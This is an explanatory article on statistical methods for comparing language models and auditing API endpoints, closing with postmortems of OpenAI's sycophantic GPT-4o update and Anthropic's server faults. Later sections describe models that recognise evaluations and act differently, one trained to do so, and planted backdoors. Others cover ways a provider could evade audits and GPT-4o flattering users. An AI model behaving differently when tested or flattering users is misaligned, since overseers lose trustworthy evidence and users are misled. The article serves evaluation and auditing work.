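With 200 outputs per model, the power to detect this gap is only about 10%. The smallest increase she could reliably detect is about ten points, from 10% to 20%. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an equivalent limit for its own groups of 200. Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times the sample.

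Small samples also exaggerate the differences that turn out to be statistically significant. If the true gap is 2 points, a comparison with 200 outputs per model reaches significance only when the observed gap is at least 6 points, three times the true gap.

When both models answer the same benchmark questions, the sample size depends on churn:

n = 7.85 × (churn − gap²) / gap²

With 12% churn, detecting a 2-point gap takes about 2,350 shared questions. If the scores are treated as unrelated samples, it takes about 9,800 questions per model when accuracy is near 50%. Singh calculates that pairing the scores also reduces the number of questions needed for equivalence tests, by a factor of 2.3 to 14.7 depending on the benchmark.

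These formulas are approximations. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) found that the textbook formula was inaccurate at the sample sizes it recommended for the paper's own tests. A safer method is to simulate many sets of outputs with a chosen gap, run the planned test on each set, and count how often it detects the gap. The paper also notes that researchers who evaluate language models rarely plan sample sizes and usually use however many items the dataset contains.

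### Why "observed power" adds nothing

Some researchers calculate power after seeing the results by assuming that the true gap equals the observed one. This only restates the p-value. A result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 has an observed power of about 50%, and every non-significant result has less.

If the reference model refuses 20 of 200 prompts and the candidate refuses 24, the p-value is about 0.52 and the observed power is about 10%. If the candidate also refuses 20, the p-value is 1 and the observed power is 5%. The comparison is equally capable of detecting a ten-point gap in both cases.

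*Agentic Scaffolding* reports an "achieved power" above 0.99 for its main result, which adds nothing to the reported p-value of below 0.001. The paper handles one of its null results better. It found no significant correlation across six models, calculated that detecting a correlation of 0.5 would take about 29 models, and called the result inconclusive.

The smallest detectable difference can legitimately be calculated from the noise in the data, but not from the observed gap. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a study of how stored memories drift when they pass between language models, tested a change to its method on 172 items. Its drift score moved by 0.009, which was not significant. The study estimated from the standard errors that it could reliably detect only changes of about 0.033 or more. Whether the null result is useful depends on whether a change of 0.033 would matter.

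*JudgeSense* (2026), which measures how much the wording of a prompt affects language models that grade answers, compares each minimum detectable difference with the observed effect. On three of its four tasks, the observed effect was smaller in 36 of 68 cases, which it calls underpowered. But by this standard, even a very precise measurement would count as underpowered if the observed effect were close to zero. Comparing the minimum detectable differences with 0.02, the largest change that *JudgeSense* treats as unimportant, would be more informative.

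### Rare behaviour

If a model does something in 1% of its outputs, a sample of 100 outputs has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of containing no example of it. At a rate of 0.8%, the chance is 45%. A routing error at Anthropic, described later, initially affected 0.8% of requests.

When an evaluator sees no cases in *n* outputs, she can still calculate an upper limit on the rate. The highest rate that would give this result at least 5% of the time solves

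(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a sample of 300 outputs contains zero cases, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the true rate, with 95% confidence. For 200 outputs, the bound is 1.5%.

Comparing two models takes more data. Suppose the reference model never shows the behaviour and the candidate shows it 1% of the time. If the models were the same, each case would be equally likely to come from either, so five cases against none would have a two-sided p-value of 2 × (½)^5, or 0.06. The evaluator needs at least six against none to get below 0.05, and about 790 outputs per model to have an 80% chance of seeing that many.

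*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines eight collections of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. At a harm rate of 1%, their power to detect a halving was 15% to 59%. Reaching 80% power would take about 4,670 prompts per model. The paper is a single-author preprint from a security vendor's laboratory, but these calculations use standard formulas and are easy to check.

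Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Zero harmful answers to 520 prompts would be about 14 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.5% as at 1%. The result would be only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it is weak evidence about whether very rare harms have halved.

Choosing better prompts can help more than adding prompts. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a red-team exercise succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If unsafe models respond harmfully to 0.1% of ordinary prompts and safe models to 0.05%, one failed exercise is as much evidence that a model is safe as about 4,400 harmless answers to ordinary prompts. An exercise that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model would provide no evidence.

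### Repeated samples from the same prompts

Evaluators often collect several answers to each prompt. These answers tend to resemble one another, so they carry less information about prompts in general than the same number of answers to different prompts. If ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt and *m* is the number of answers per prompt, then

effective sample size = total outputs / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

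With 25 prompts, 10 answers to each and a correlation of 0.3 between answers to the same prompt, the 250 outputs are equivalent to 250 / 3.7, or about 68 independent ones. Collecting more answers to the same prompts would help only a little, since even an unlimited number would be equivalent to about 25 / 0.3, or 83. Adding new prompts can increase the effective sample size without limit.

Sampling more answers per prompt makes much smaller differences detectable when answers to the same prompt vary widely. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 example by Miller in which resampling each question lowered the minimum detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%. The variance of the estimated difference must have fallen by about two-thirds, so at least that share of the original variance came from randomness within questions.

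The correction applies when the 25 prompts represent a larger population, as in the claim that the candidate refuses more medical questions in general. It doesn't apply to a claim about those 25 prompts alone, because the choice of prompts then adds no error. It also doesn't apply to a test of whether the models are identical, since a proven difference on even one prompt shows that they aren't.

When both models answer the same prompts, the evaluator can calculate the difference between them on each prompt and use the 25 differences as her data. A prompt that both models usually refuse then adds little noise.

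A permutation test should swap model labels only among answers to the same prompt. Suppose average answer length has a standard deviation of 200 words across prompts, while answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 20. With 250 answers from each model, the gap in mean length has a standard error of about 1.8 words, because both models answered every prompt equally often and the differences between prompts cancel. Shuffling labels across prompts would give one group more of the long-answer prompts by chance, and the shuffled gaps would have a standard deviation of about 18 words. A real gap of 10 words would then look like noise.

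Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, shuffle labels within each prompt for this kind of comparison. Their test finds differences on the chosen prompts. To make a claim about the average gap on prompts in general, the evaluator should instead swap all of a prompt's labels together, so that each prompt counts as one observation.

### The noise floor

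The noise floor is how much a statistic varies when an evaluator compares a model with itself. Temperature sampling usually causes most of this variation. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draws but not the rounding differences described earlier.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away. Adding the two small numbers first gives 101. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, explain that the order of additions often depends on how many requests a server processes together, as well as on its chips and software. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some parts of the network for each token, other people's requests can also affect which parts process a token. They cite a test by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab in which a large Qwen3 model gave 80 different answers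 to one prompt in 1,000 runs at temperature zero. Special software can prevent this variation on fixed hardware, but API users rarely control the hardware.

An evaluator can measure the noise floor by comparing the reference model with itself many times, using the same number of prompts and answers as in the real comparison. She can then set her threshold at the value that only 5% of these self-comparisons exceed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* used 1,000 self-comparisons for each of five models, mixing the test prompts with random user requests to imitate a busy server. The paper also reports that GPT-4.1's log-probabilities for the single-letter prompt "x" kept fluctuating around their averages over two weeks.

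Self-comparisons can also reveal a badly calibrated test. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared each of three models with itself on two types of GPU. At a nominal false positive rate of 5%, an MMD test reported a difference in 8% to 14% of trials. A test that pooled scores from all prompts reported one in at most 0.4%, probably because pooling inflated the expected noise, as shuffling labels across prompts does.

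The runs used to compare a model with itself determine which changes count as noise. Karvonen and colleagues pooled runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, from different GPUs and setups. Their main test then could not reliably detect a temperature increase from 1.0 to 1.1, even with 10,000 tokens. When the hardware and software matched, the test needed only a few thousand tokens to detect the increase. One widely used software library caused such large deviations that they left it out of the main baseline. Whether to accept those deviations as noise depends on what the user needs from the model.

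### Ranks and shared random seeds

An auditor who can run the reference model herself can remove much of this noise. Zhu and colleagues' rank-based uniformity test works as follows:

1. Send 100 different prompts to the API, once each.
2. Generate 100 answers to each prompt with the reference model.
3. Score every answer by how far down the reference model's ranking of likely next tokens its tokens were, averaged on a logarithmic scale.
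4. For each prompt, find the share of reference answers that scored lower than the API's answer, breaking ties at random.
5. Test whether these 100 shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the models are the same, the API's answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among the reference answers. If 80 of the 100 shares are above 0.5, the API is choosing unlikely tokens too often. The auditor compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so a prompt that naturally leads to unusual answers doesn't distort the result.

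The table gives the power of three tests, averaged over the share of requests a provider sends to the altered model, from none to all. An average power of about 0.05 is no better than the false positive rate.

| Altered model | Rank test | MMD | Pooled scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 | 0.017 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.474 |
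| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 | 0.005 |

The rank test was usually the best at detecting 4-bit versions, but no test reliably detected the 8-bit ones. The comparison somewhat favours the rank test because, although all three tests made 100 API calls, MMD used only 10 prompts and far fewer reference answers.

Using the same random numbers for both models removes even more noise. In the earlier example, the reference model answers "yes" to a prompt 70% of the time and the candidate 60%. If each model draws its own random number, their answers disagree 46% of the time, but two copies of the reference model disagree 42% of the time, so the difference is hard to see. If the models instead share a random number between 0 and 1, each answers "yes" when that number is below its probability of "yes". Two copies of the reference model then never disagree, while the reference and the candidate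 disagree 10% of the time.

Karvonen and colleagues apply this idea to whole texts. Common software for running language models picks the token *i* with the largest value of

score(i) = logit(i) + T × noise(i)

The logit is the model's score for the token, *T* is the temperature, and the noise comes from a random seed. An auditor who knows the seed can recreate the noise, run the reference model on the provider's text, and work out which token should have been chosen at each step. If the provider's token is different, she records how far its score was below the expected token's.

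Suppose "yes" has a logit of 2.0 and "no" has 1.5, and the noise at temperature 1 is −0.3 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no". The scores are then 1.7 and 1.9, so an honest provider returns "no", even with rounding errors of up to 0.05. A compressed model with logits of 2.2 and 1.4 would return "yes", and the auditor would record a deviation of 0.2.

When the provider was honest, over 98% of tokens matched. The method distinguished 4-bit models from the originals almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, storing some intermediate results at lower precision. For some changes, comparing average log-probabilities without the shared seed needed 5 to 10 times as much data. A provider could also defeat that comparison by adjusting a compressed model's temperature until its average matched the original's, but this adjustment had little effect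 on the shared-seed test.

The method requires the model's weights and knowledge of how the provider samples tokens. Karvonen and colleagues used it to audit five public providers of Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero, where it needs no seed. However, a dishonest provider could pass such an audit by running the proper model only for requests at temperature zero.

### How much data long text would need

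With no access beyond sampled text, an auditor faces a mathematical limit. Chan, Valiant and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, worked out how many samples anyone needs to tell two identical distributions from two that differ by at least a given amount. If there are *N* possible outputs and ε is twice the total variation distance, the number is proportional to the larger of

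N^(2/3) / ε^(4/3) and N^(1/2) / ε²

This is for a test that is right at least two-thirds of the time on any pair of distributions. For a total variation distance of 0.1, ε is 0.2. Ignoring the constant, which the theorem leaves unspecified, the formula gives:

| Output | Possible outputs | Samples, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| One of four options | 4 | 50 |
| One Llama 3 token | 128,256 | 22,000 |
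| Ten tokens | about 10^51 | about 10^35 |
| 250 tokens | about 10^1277 | about 10^852 |

According to the formula in *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (2020), cutting the error probability from one-third to 1% raises the required sample size by a factor of only about 1.6 when *N*, the number of possible outputs, is large. Large samples are needed mainly because there are so many possible outputs.

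*Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2010) explains that two distributions are hardest to tell apart when they agree on every common output and differ only on rare ones. Repeats of the common outputs don't help distinguish them, and the rare outputs hardly ever repeat.

The limit applies only to a test that must work for every possible pair of models. Two real models usually differ in many common words, which is why Gao and colleagues could detect changes with a few hundred answers. But no feasible sample of long text can rule out every difference of a given size, which is another reason to use targeted statistics or questions with few possible answers. If an evaluator also wants to accept models that are close but not identical, the required sample size rises to roughly N / log N for a fixed distance.

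### Testing many statistics at once

An evaluator who compares 20 independent statistics at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false positive when the models are identical. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025 here. Distinguishing a 10% refusal rate from 12% then takes about 7,300 outputs per model instead of 3,840. With 200 outputs per model, the smallest detectable difference rises from about 10 points to 14, so a null result rules out less.

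*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of language models that stand in for survey respondents, compared all 666 pairs of 37 models with 100 observations each. The smallest difference it could reliably detect was 0.28 standard deviations for a single pair, but 0.48 after correction for all the pairs. Getting back to 0.28 would take about three times as much data. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing evaluation results, reanalysed a public leaderboard of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours were not significant after correction.

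The evaluator can reduce this loss of power by choosing one or two main statistics in advance. If she needs all 20, she can run a permutation test, dividing each gap by its standard error and recording the largest result in every shuffle. She then compares her observed gaps, scaled the same way, with these maxima. This usually loses less power than the Bonferroni correction when the statistics are correlated, as answer length and the number of distinct words are.

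An auditor who tests an API every few hours faces the same problem and will eventually get a false alarm. Leshin and colleagues collect 800 short answers each time and compare them with an earlier baseline. They combine the results using e-values, measures of evidence that average at most 1 when nothing has changed. If an auditor multiplies independent e-values, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 without a real change is at most 5%.

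In the experiments, the system detected changes of model, software and numerical precision at the first check after the change. It took 18 checks, or 14,400 answers, to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, so the first few checks alone would have shown no difference.

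## How prompts and settings hide or reveal a difference

A comparison of two models gives evidence only about the prompts and settings that the evaluator used. In Gao and colleagues' audit, three Llama endpoints passed when the prompts were Wikipedia snippets but failed on other prompts. Amazon's version of Llama 3 8B failed only on general chat questions, Groq's version of Llama 3.1 8B failed only on coding problems, and Fireworks' version of Llama 3.1 8B failed on both. Gao and colleagues suggest that chat and coding prompts require more knowledge, which may make them more sensitive to changes such as compression. Output length may also have mattered, since the chat and coding answers could be up to 250 tokens long and the Wikipedia continuations only 50.

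### Two tokens at two temperatures

Suppose a prompt leaves a model with only two plausible next tokens, and an update raises the score of one of them by 0.01. The probability of that token is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap / T))

where the gap is its score minus the other token's score, and *T* is the temperature. The table shows how the update changes this probability, and how many answers an evaluator would need from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

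| Scores before the update | Temperature | Before | After | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 1 | 0.500 | 0.5025 | 630,000 |
| Tied | 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 66 |
| 1 apart | 1 | 0.731 | 0.733 | 800,000 |
| 1 apart | 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | No feasible number |

Lowering the temperature makes the update much easier to detect if the two tokens' scores start out tied, but hides it if they start 1 apart. With a gap of 1 and a temperature of 0.01, the less likely token has a probability of about 4 × 10^−44, so both versions will give the same answer every time.

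### Border inputs

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, built a monitoring method on this effect. They call a prompt a border input if two or more tokens tie for the highest score. Their theory measures how easily anyone could detect a small update from the first token of the model's answer:

signal-to-noise² = Var(shift in score) / T²

The variance is over the possible tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. If the update raises every token's score by the same amount, the variance is zero and the probabilities don't change. With only two tokens, the formula becomes p(1 − p) × s² / T², where *p* is the probability of one token and *s* is the change in the gap between their scores. For the tied tokens in the example, the result is 0.000025 at a temperature of 1 and 0.25 at a temperature of 0.01, which is 10,000 times as large.

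Now let *k* be the number of tokens that tie for the highest score. Chauvin and colleagues prove that as the temperature approaches zero, there are two possibilities:

- If k = 1, signal-to-noise² → 0. The top token takes almost all the probability, and the variance shrinks even faster than T² does.
- If k ≥ 2, signal-to-noise² → ∞. The tied tokens share the probability equally, so the variance levels off while T² keeps shrinking.

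The result for ties holds only if the update shifts the tied tokens' scores by different amounts, which almost any change to the weights will do. The paper calls the sharp contrast between the two cases a phase transition. The theorem covers only small updates, and a large one can change the top token even when one token clearly leads.

Ties would almost never happen in exact arithmetic, but rounding creates them. The run-to-run variation described earlier can then make a model give different answers to a border input even at temperature zero. Chauvin and colleagues also found that many endpoints seem to behave differently at exactly zero than just above it, perhaps because the software treats zero as a special case. A comparison at temperature zero may therefore be weak evidence of how the models compare even at 0.01.

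### Finding border inputs and monitoring them

The method needs only the text that an API returns:

1. Send very short prompts, typically one token long, three times each at the lowest available temperature.
2. Keep the prompts whose answers don't all begin with the same token.
3. Collect 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a baseline.
4. At each later check, collect three more answers to each prompt, and average the total variation distance from the baseline over the five prompts.

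If every border input gives two tokens equally often, this average will be about 0.25 when nothing has changed, because three answers can't split evenly between two tokens. It will be about 0.5 if an update breaks all the ties.

Sending each prompt three times finds a border input in slightly fewer requests, on average, than sending it twice. If a fraction *f* of prompts are border inputs, the average is 4/f requests with two tries per prompt and 4/f − 2/3 with three. Four tries would take fewer requests than three only if more than three-quarters of prompts were border inputs. In laboratory tests on nine open models, the searches found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs among 20,000 prompts, about 0.5% to 6%.

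Those tests used TinyChange, a set of graded changes to models that a later section describes. Border inputs achieved an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices. The best version of Gao and colleagues' test reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. Border inputs could also detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example, with an AUC of 0.87. A method that tracked answers to MMLU questions did poorly.

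Chauvin and colleagues then searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, which covered 78 models from 34 providers. They found at least one on 78% of the endpoints and at least five on 69%. The sample included only fairly cheap endpoints, so these figures may not hold for the most expensive models. They could not test two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the reasoning contains the first tokens the model writes.

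In a separate study, they looked for border inputs on 93 endpoints and monitored the 53 that had any, once a day for 23 days. Eight showed a lasting change. One matched a public notice from Together AI that it had begun redirecting requests for Mistral 7B to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Most of the others have no such confirmation, and the number of changes the method missed is unknown. The method excluded changes that lasted less than four days and couldn't monitor the 40 endpoints without border inputs.

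Border inputs also can't detect faults in how an endpoint samples at higher temperatures, because every check uses the lowest temperature. Many people use endpoints at higher temperatures.

### Fixed prompts for every model

A border input is specific to one model. A prompt that is a border input on one endpoint has 2.4 times the odds of other prompts of being one on another endpoint that serves the same model, but only 1.07 times the odds if the second endpoint serves a different model. An auditor therefore has to search for border inputs again for each model, and perhaps after each change, and can't use one model's border inputs to measure how far it is from another.

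Leshin and colleagues use the same prompts for every endpoint, which makes their results comparable across providers. When they compared providers of the model Kimi K2 in November 2025, each provider's answers were closest to its own earlier answers. The endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's creator, was completely stable that month, while nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint detected a change. In December, their system detected a change at another provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed.

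*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* also uses fixed prompts, but they are five questions with few possible answers, each sent 50 times. The table compares the three designs.

| | Prompts | Preparation | Requests per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauvin and colleagues | Found separately for each endpoint | A search, then 250 requests | 15 |
| Leshin and colleagues | Same for all endpoints | 800 requests | 800 |
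| *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* | Same five questions for all models | 5,000 requests to a trusted endpoint | 250 |

The five questions are good at detecting when a relay, or API reseller, has replaced one model with another. The study tested all 240 possible substitutions among 16 models. The average p-value was about 0.5 to 0.6 for endpoints that served the advertised model and usually between 0.001 and 0.0001 for substitutes. An audit costs less than five cents.

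For four of the models, the study also reports how often the audit reached the right decision, which was more than 99.5% of the time with 50 answers per question. This is slightly less impressive than it sounds, because the average covers 15 substitutes and only one honest endpoint, and an audit that rejected all of them would score 93.75%. With 10 answers per question, the audit of GLM-5.3 scored less than that, at 91.5%.

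The study then kept the model the same and changed its instructions or settings. Some changes it classed as minor, such as a neutral system prompt or a slightly different temperature, often caused the test to reject GPT-6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek Flash, though Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of the time after every minor change. After moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer in lower case or in JSON (a standard data format), DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% of the time. A rejection therefore doesn't prove that the relay swapped the model. But Claude and DeepSeek also passed every time after some changes the study classed as large, so a pass doesn't prove that the relay left the instructions alone.

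Most of these audits also turned off extended reasoning where possible. Someone who uses a model with reasoning on would need to repeat the comparison with it on.

A dishonest relay could also recognise fixed questions, send them to the real model and send everything else to a cheaper one. Prompts found separately for each endpoint are harder to list in advance, but a provider could still notice a customer who sends the same odd token every hour.

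### What greedy decoding and short answers miss

Auditors often compare models at temperature zero, also called greedy decoding, where the software always picks the most likely token. Gao and colleagues point out that this comparison tests only whether the models' most likely tokens match, while users often sample at higher temperatures.

Suppose that when asked about a dangerous drug interaction, both models are most likely to answer "dangerous". At temperature 1, the reference model wrongly answers "safe" 2% of the time and the candidate 30% of the time, so the candidate would give the wrong answer to 28 more users in every hundred. With greedy decoding, both models always answer "dangerous", so the comparison finds no difference.

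Greedy decoding can also hide a loss of variety, because an evaluator sees only the most likely continuation. For a text about a book of interviews, Gao and colleagues show three continuations from the original Llama 3 8B and three from Perplexity's endpoint. The original gave a different publication year or described the book differently each time, while Perplexity's endpoint gave the same publisher, city and year in all three.

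Longer answers make comparisons under greedy decoding more sensitive, because each token is another chance for the models to diverge. If two models' most likely tokens differ at 0.5% of positions, independently at each one, their one-token answers will match 99.5% of the time, but their 200-token answers only 37% of the time.

Multiple-choice benchmarks can miss differences that longer outputs would reveal, because the model usually has to produce only one letter after a text that someone else wrote. In a long answer or a conversation, the model continues its own earlier text, including any mistakes, and short-answer benchmarks rarely test this.

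Small differences can also add up over a long task. Suppose the reference model gets each step right 99% of the time and the candidate 97%, and one mistake ruins the result. The gap is 2 percentage points on a single step, but over 20 steps the success rates are 0.99^20 and 0.97^20, or about 82% and 54%. Real agents sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, so the actual gap could be smaller. It could also be larger if the candidate is worse at recovering from mistakes, which a one-step test can't measure.

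### Rare triggers

Ordinary fine-tuning usually affects a model's answers to many unrelated prompts, which is why single-token prompts can detect it. Some differences affect far fewer prompts. For example, a model might behave normally unless the prompt contains a certain phrase, date or company name.

If the trigger appears in one prompt out of 100,000, an evaluator who draws 1,000 random prompts has a 99% chance of missing it. Sampling more answers to the same prompts won't help. Guessing the trigger is also hopeless if it is an arbitrary string, since there are about 3.5 × 10^25 possible sequences of five Llama 3 tokens.

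An evaluator may do better if she can guess what kind of trigger someone would choose. Her test prompts could include the names of her organisation and its competitors, dates after the model's release, and the prompts of customers whom someone might want to target. If she has a baseline from before the trigger was added, border inputs might also reveal that someone changed the weights, but not what the change does. However, Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some planted differences are undetectable by any efficient black-box test.

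### Models that recognise a test

Being tested can itself trigger a change in a model's behaviour. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". If the candidate model behaves differently when it recognises the evaluator's prompts as a test, it may match the reference model on all of those prompts but differ from it in ordinary use.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to add type hints, which label the kind of data that code handles, to its Python code in evaluations but not in deployment. The model treats any interaction with a certain fictional evaluation company as an evaluation. If that company compared how often this model and one that always writes type hints use them, it would find no difference, however many prompts it used.

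Models without this training also carry information about whether a prompt is a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier that read the models' internal activations could distinguish evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. Models don't necessarily act on this information. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments which suggest that recognising a test and changing behaviour because of it can vary partly independently. In some tests for scheming, though, models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being evaluated, and removing this reasoning could increase covert actions.

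One way to check whether test prompts look artificial is to count how often a model mentions that it may be in a test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares this rate between safety evaluations and real use of the language model Beam. The rates were similar except on a test of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A high rate on test prompts is a useful warning, but the report notes that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

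Using prompts from real traffic should make a test harder to recognise. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute used records of its own staff's work with Claude Code, a coding agent, as examples of real use to examine whether the task or the software environment revealed the test. More realistic software environments may not be enough, because many of the risks the institute tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet do in practice. A model that knew this could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone.

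### Do sensitive prompts show anything that matters?

Chauvin and colleagues designed their method to detect any change, however small, so like other sensitive tests it can pick up differences of no practical importance. A border input may also be a meaningless fragment of text that no user would send. If the candidate starts returning the same token every time for a border input, the evaluator can't tell whether the model is now worse at medicine or slightly better.

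A match on border inputs can be more informative than a difference. If even these very sensitive prompts show no change, the provider may well be running exactly the same model, which would behave the same on other prompts too. This reasoning holds only if the provider does not treat the test prompts specially and the method can detect the changes the provider might have made. It does not help with a compressed or updated model, because the evaluator already knows that the weights have changed and needs to find out whether the change matters for her tasks.

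Someone comparing two models should start with a sample of the prompts that people actually send, and can then add more of the ones where a mistake would do serious harm. If 2% of requests are about medicine, a random sample of 1,000 prompts will include only about 20 medical ones. The evaluator could instead use 500 medical prompts and 500 others, report the medical results separately, and weight the two groups at 2% and 98% when estimating the overall difference. This makes the overall estimate less precise but provides 25 times as many medical prompts.

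She can also look for ordinary prompts that separate the models unusually well, such as questions near the limit of what the reference model knows. She shouldn't report the average difference on these prompts as an estimate of the difference in everyday use, because it will be too large. Some prompts will seem to separate the models by chance, so she needs to confirm her choices with fresh answers.

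## Three changes that users noticed and evaluations missed

Companies compare each new version of a model with the old one before release, but users sometimes notice a change for the worse that those comparisons missed. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of three such episodes. Both companies wrote about their own failures after public complaints, so the accounts show how evaluations can fail but not how often they do. There is usually no public report of a bad update that evaluations stopped or that nobody noticed. The companies also don't give the sample sizes or statistical power of their evaluations.

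### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), the model praised virtually any idea, and users reported that it supported delusions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

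OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the launch. Automated evaluations of maths, coding, personality and other qualities generally looked good. The company then gave the new version to a small group of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it, judging by measures such as thumbs-up ratings and usage. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off but didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. No evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time.

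None of the statistics in the comparison measured sycophancy, so a larger sample would not have revealed the change. Sycophancy may even have improved the update's A/B test results. Suppose users approve of 60% of frank answers and 70% of flattering ones, and an update raises the share of flattering answers from 10% to 40%. The approval rate then rises from 61% to 64%, and a larger test would only make the evaluator more confident that the update is an improvement.

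OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it used in training, and thinks they probably amplified the shift towards agreeable answers. Training and testing therefore relied partly on the same measure, so the test was unlikely to reveal that the measure was misleading. The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes may have caused the sycophancy in combination, an effect that testing each change separately can't detect.

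OpenAI launched the update because it gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' doubts, and it later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well, so it's hard to know how reliable their doubts are as a warning.

OpenAI announced that it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, try some updates on volunteers first, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B test looked good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A sycophancy evaluation can catch only a repeat of this problem, but volunteers and testers might also notice problems that nobody thought to measure.

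### Anthropic's server faults

Between August and early September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made some answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them:

1. A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests from 5 August. After a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers, this rose to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
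2. From 25 August, a configuration error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong. A Thai greeting might appear in the middle of an English answer, or an obvious syntax error in a piece of code.
3. New code for choosing tokens triggered an older compiler bug, which sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

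Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first, but none of these steps caught the faults.

A small test could easily have missed the routing error in its early weeks. The probability that 100 random requests include no misrouted ones is

0.992^100 ≈ 0.45

To have a 95% chance of including at least one, an evaluator needs

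ln(0.05) / ln(0.992) ≈ 373 requests

This assumes that the requests are independent, but Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so follow-up requests usually went to the same server as the first. If the evaluator sent 37 conversations of ten requests each, and every conversation stayed on one server, her chance of including a misrouted conversation would be only 26%. Sticky routing also gave some users one bad answer after another. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in this period had at least one misrouted message.

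Misrouting a small share of requests barely changes a benchmark score. Suppose a model solves 80% of problems on the right servers and 40% on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, its score falls by 0.32 points. An evaluator who treats the two versions' scores as independent samples would need about 250,000 answers from each version to detect that drop with 80% power. If 16% are misrouted, the score falls by 6.4 points, and about 680 answers from each version are enough.

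Anthropic says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that the problem also didn't show up in scores because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Suppose a coding task takes 30 steps, a fault spoils 1% of the steps, and the model repairs the damage 90% of the time. About 26% of tasks then contain a spoiled step, but the fault ruins only about 3% of tasks. If the model would otherwise complete 70% of tasks, its score falls to about 68%, and detecting that drop requires running about 7,800 tasks on each version.

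Counting the spoiled steps directly would require far fewer tasks. If they contain something a working version never produces, such as Thai characters in an English answer, about 30 tasks from each version are enough. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

The company also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users, to catch faults like the routing error. Evaluations that bypass a faulty router can't detect the fault, however many prompts they use. The company also promised better tools for investigating users' reports, because privacy rules had limited engineers' access to the conversations that went wrong.

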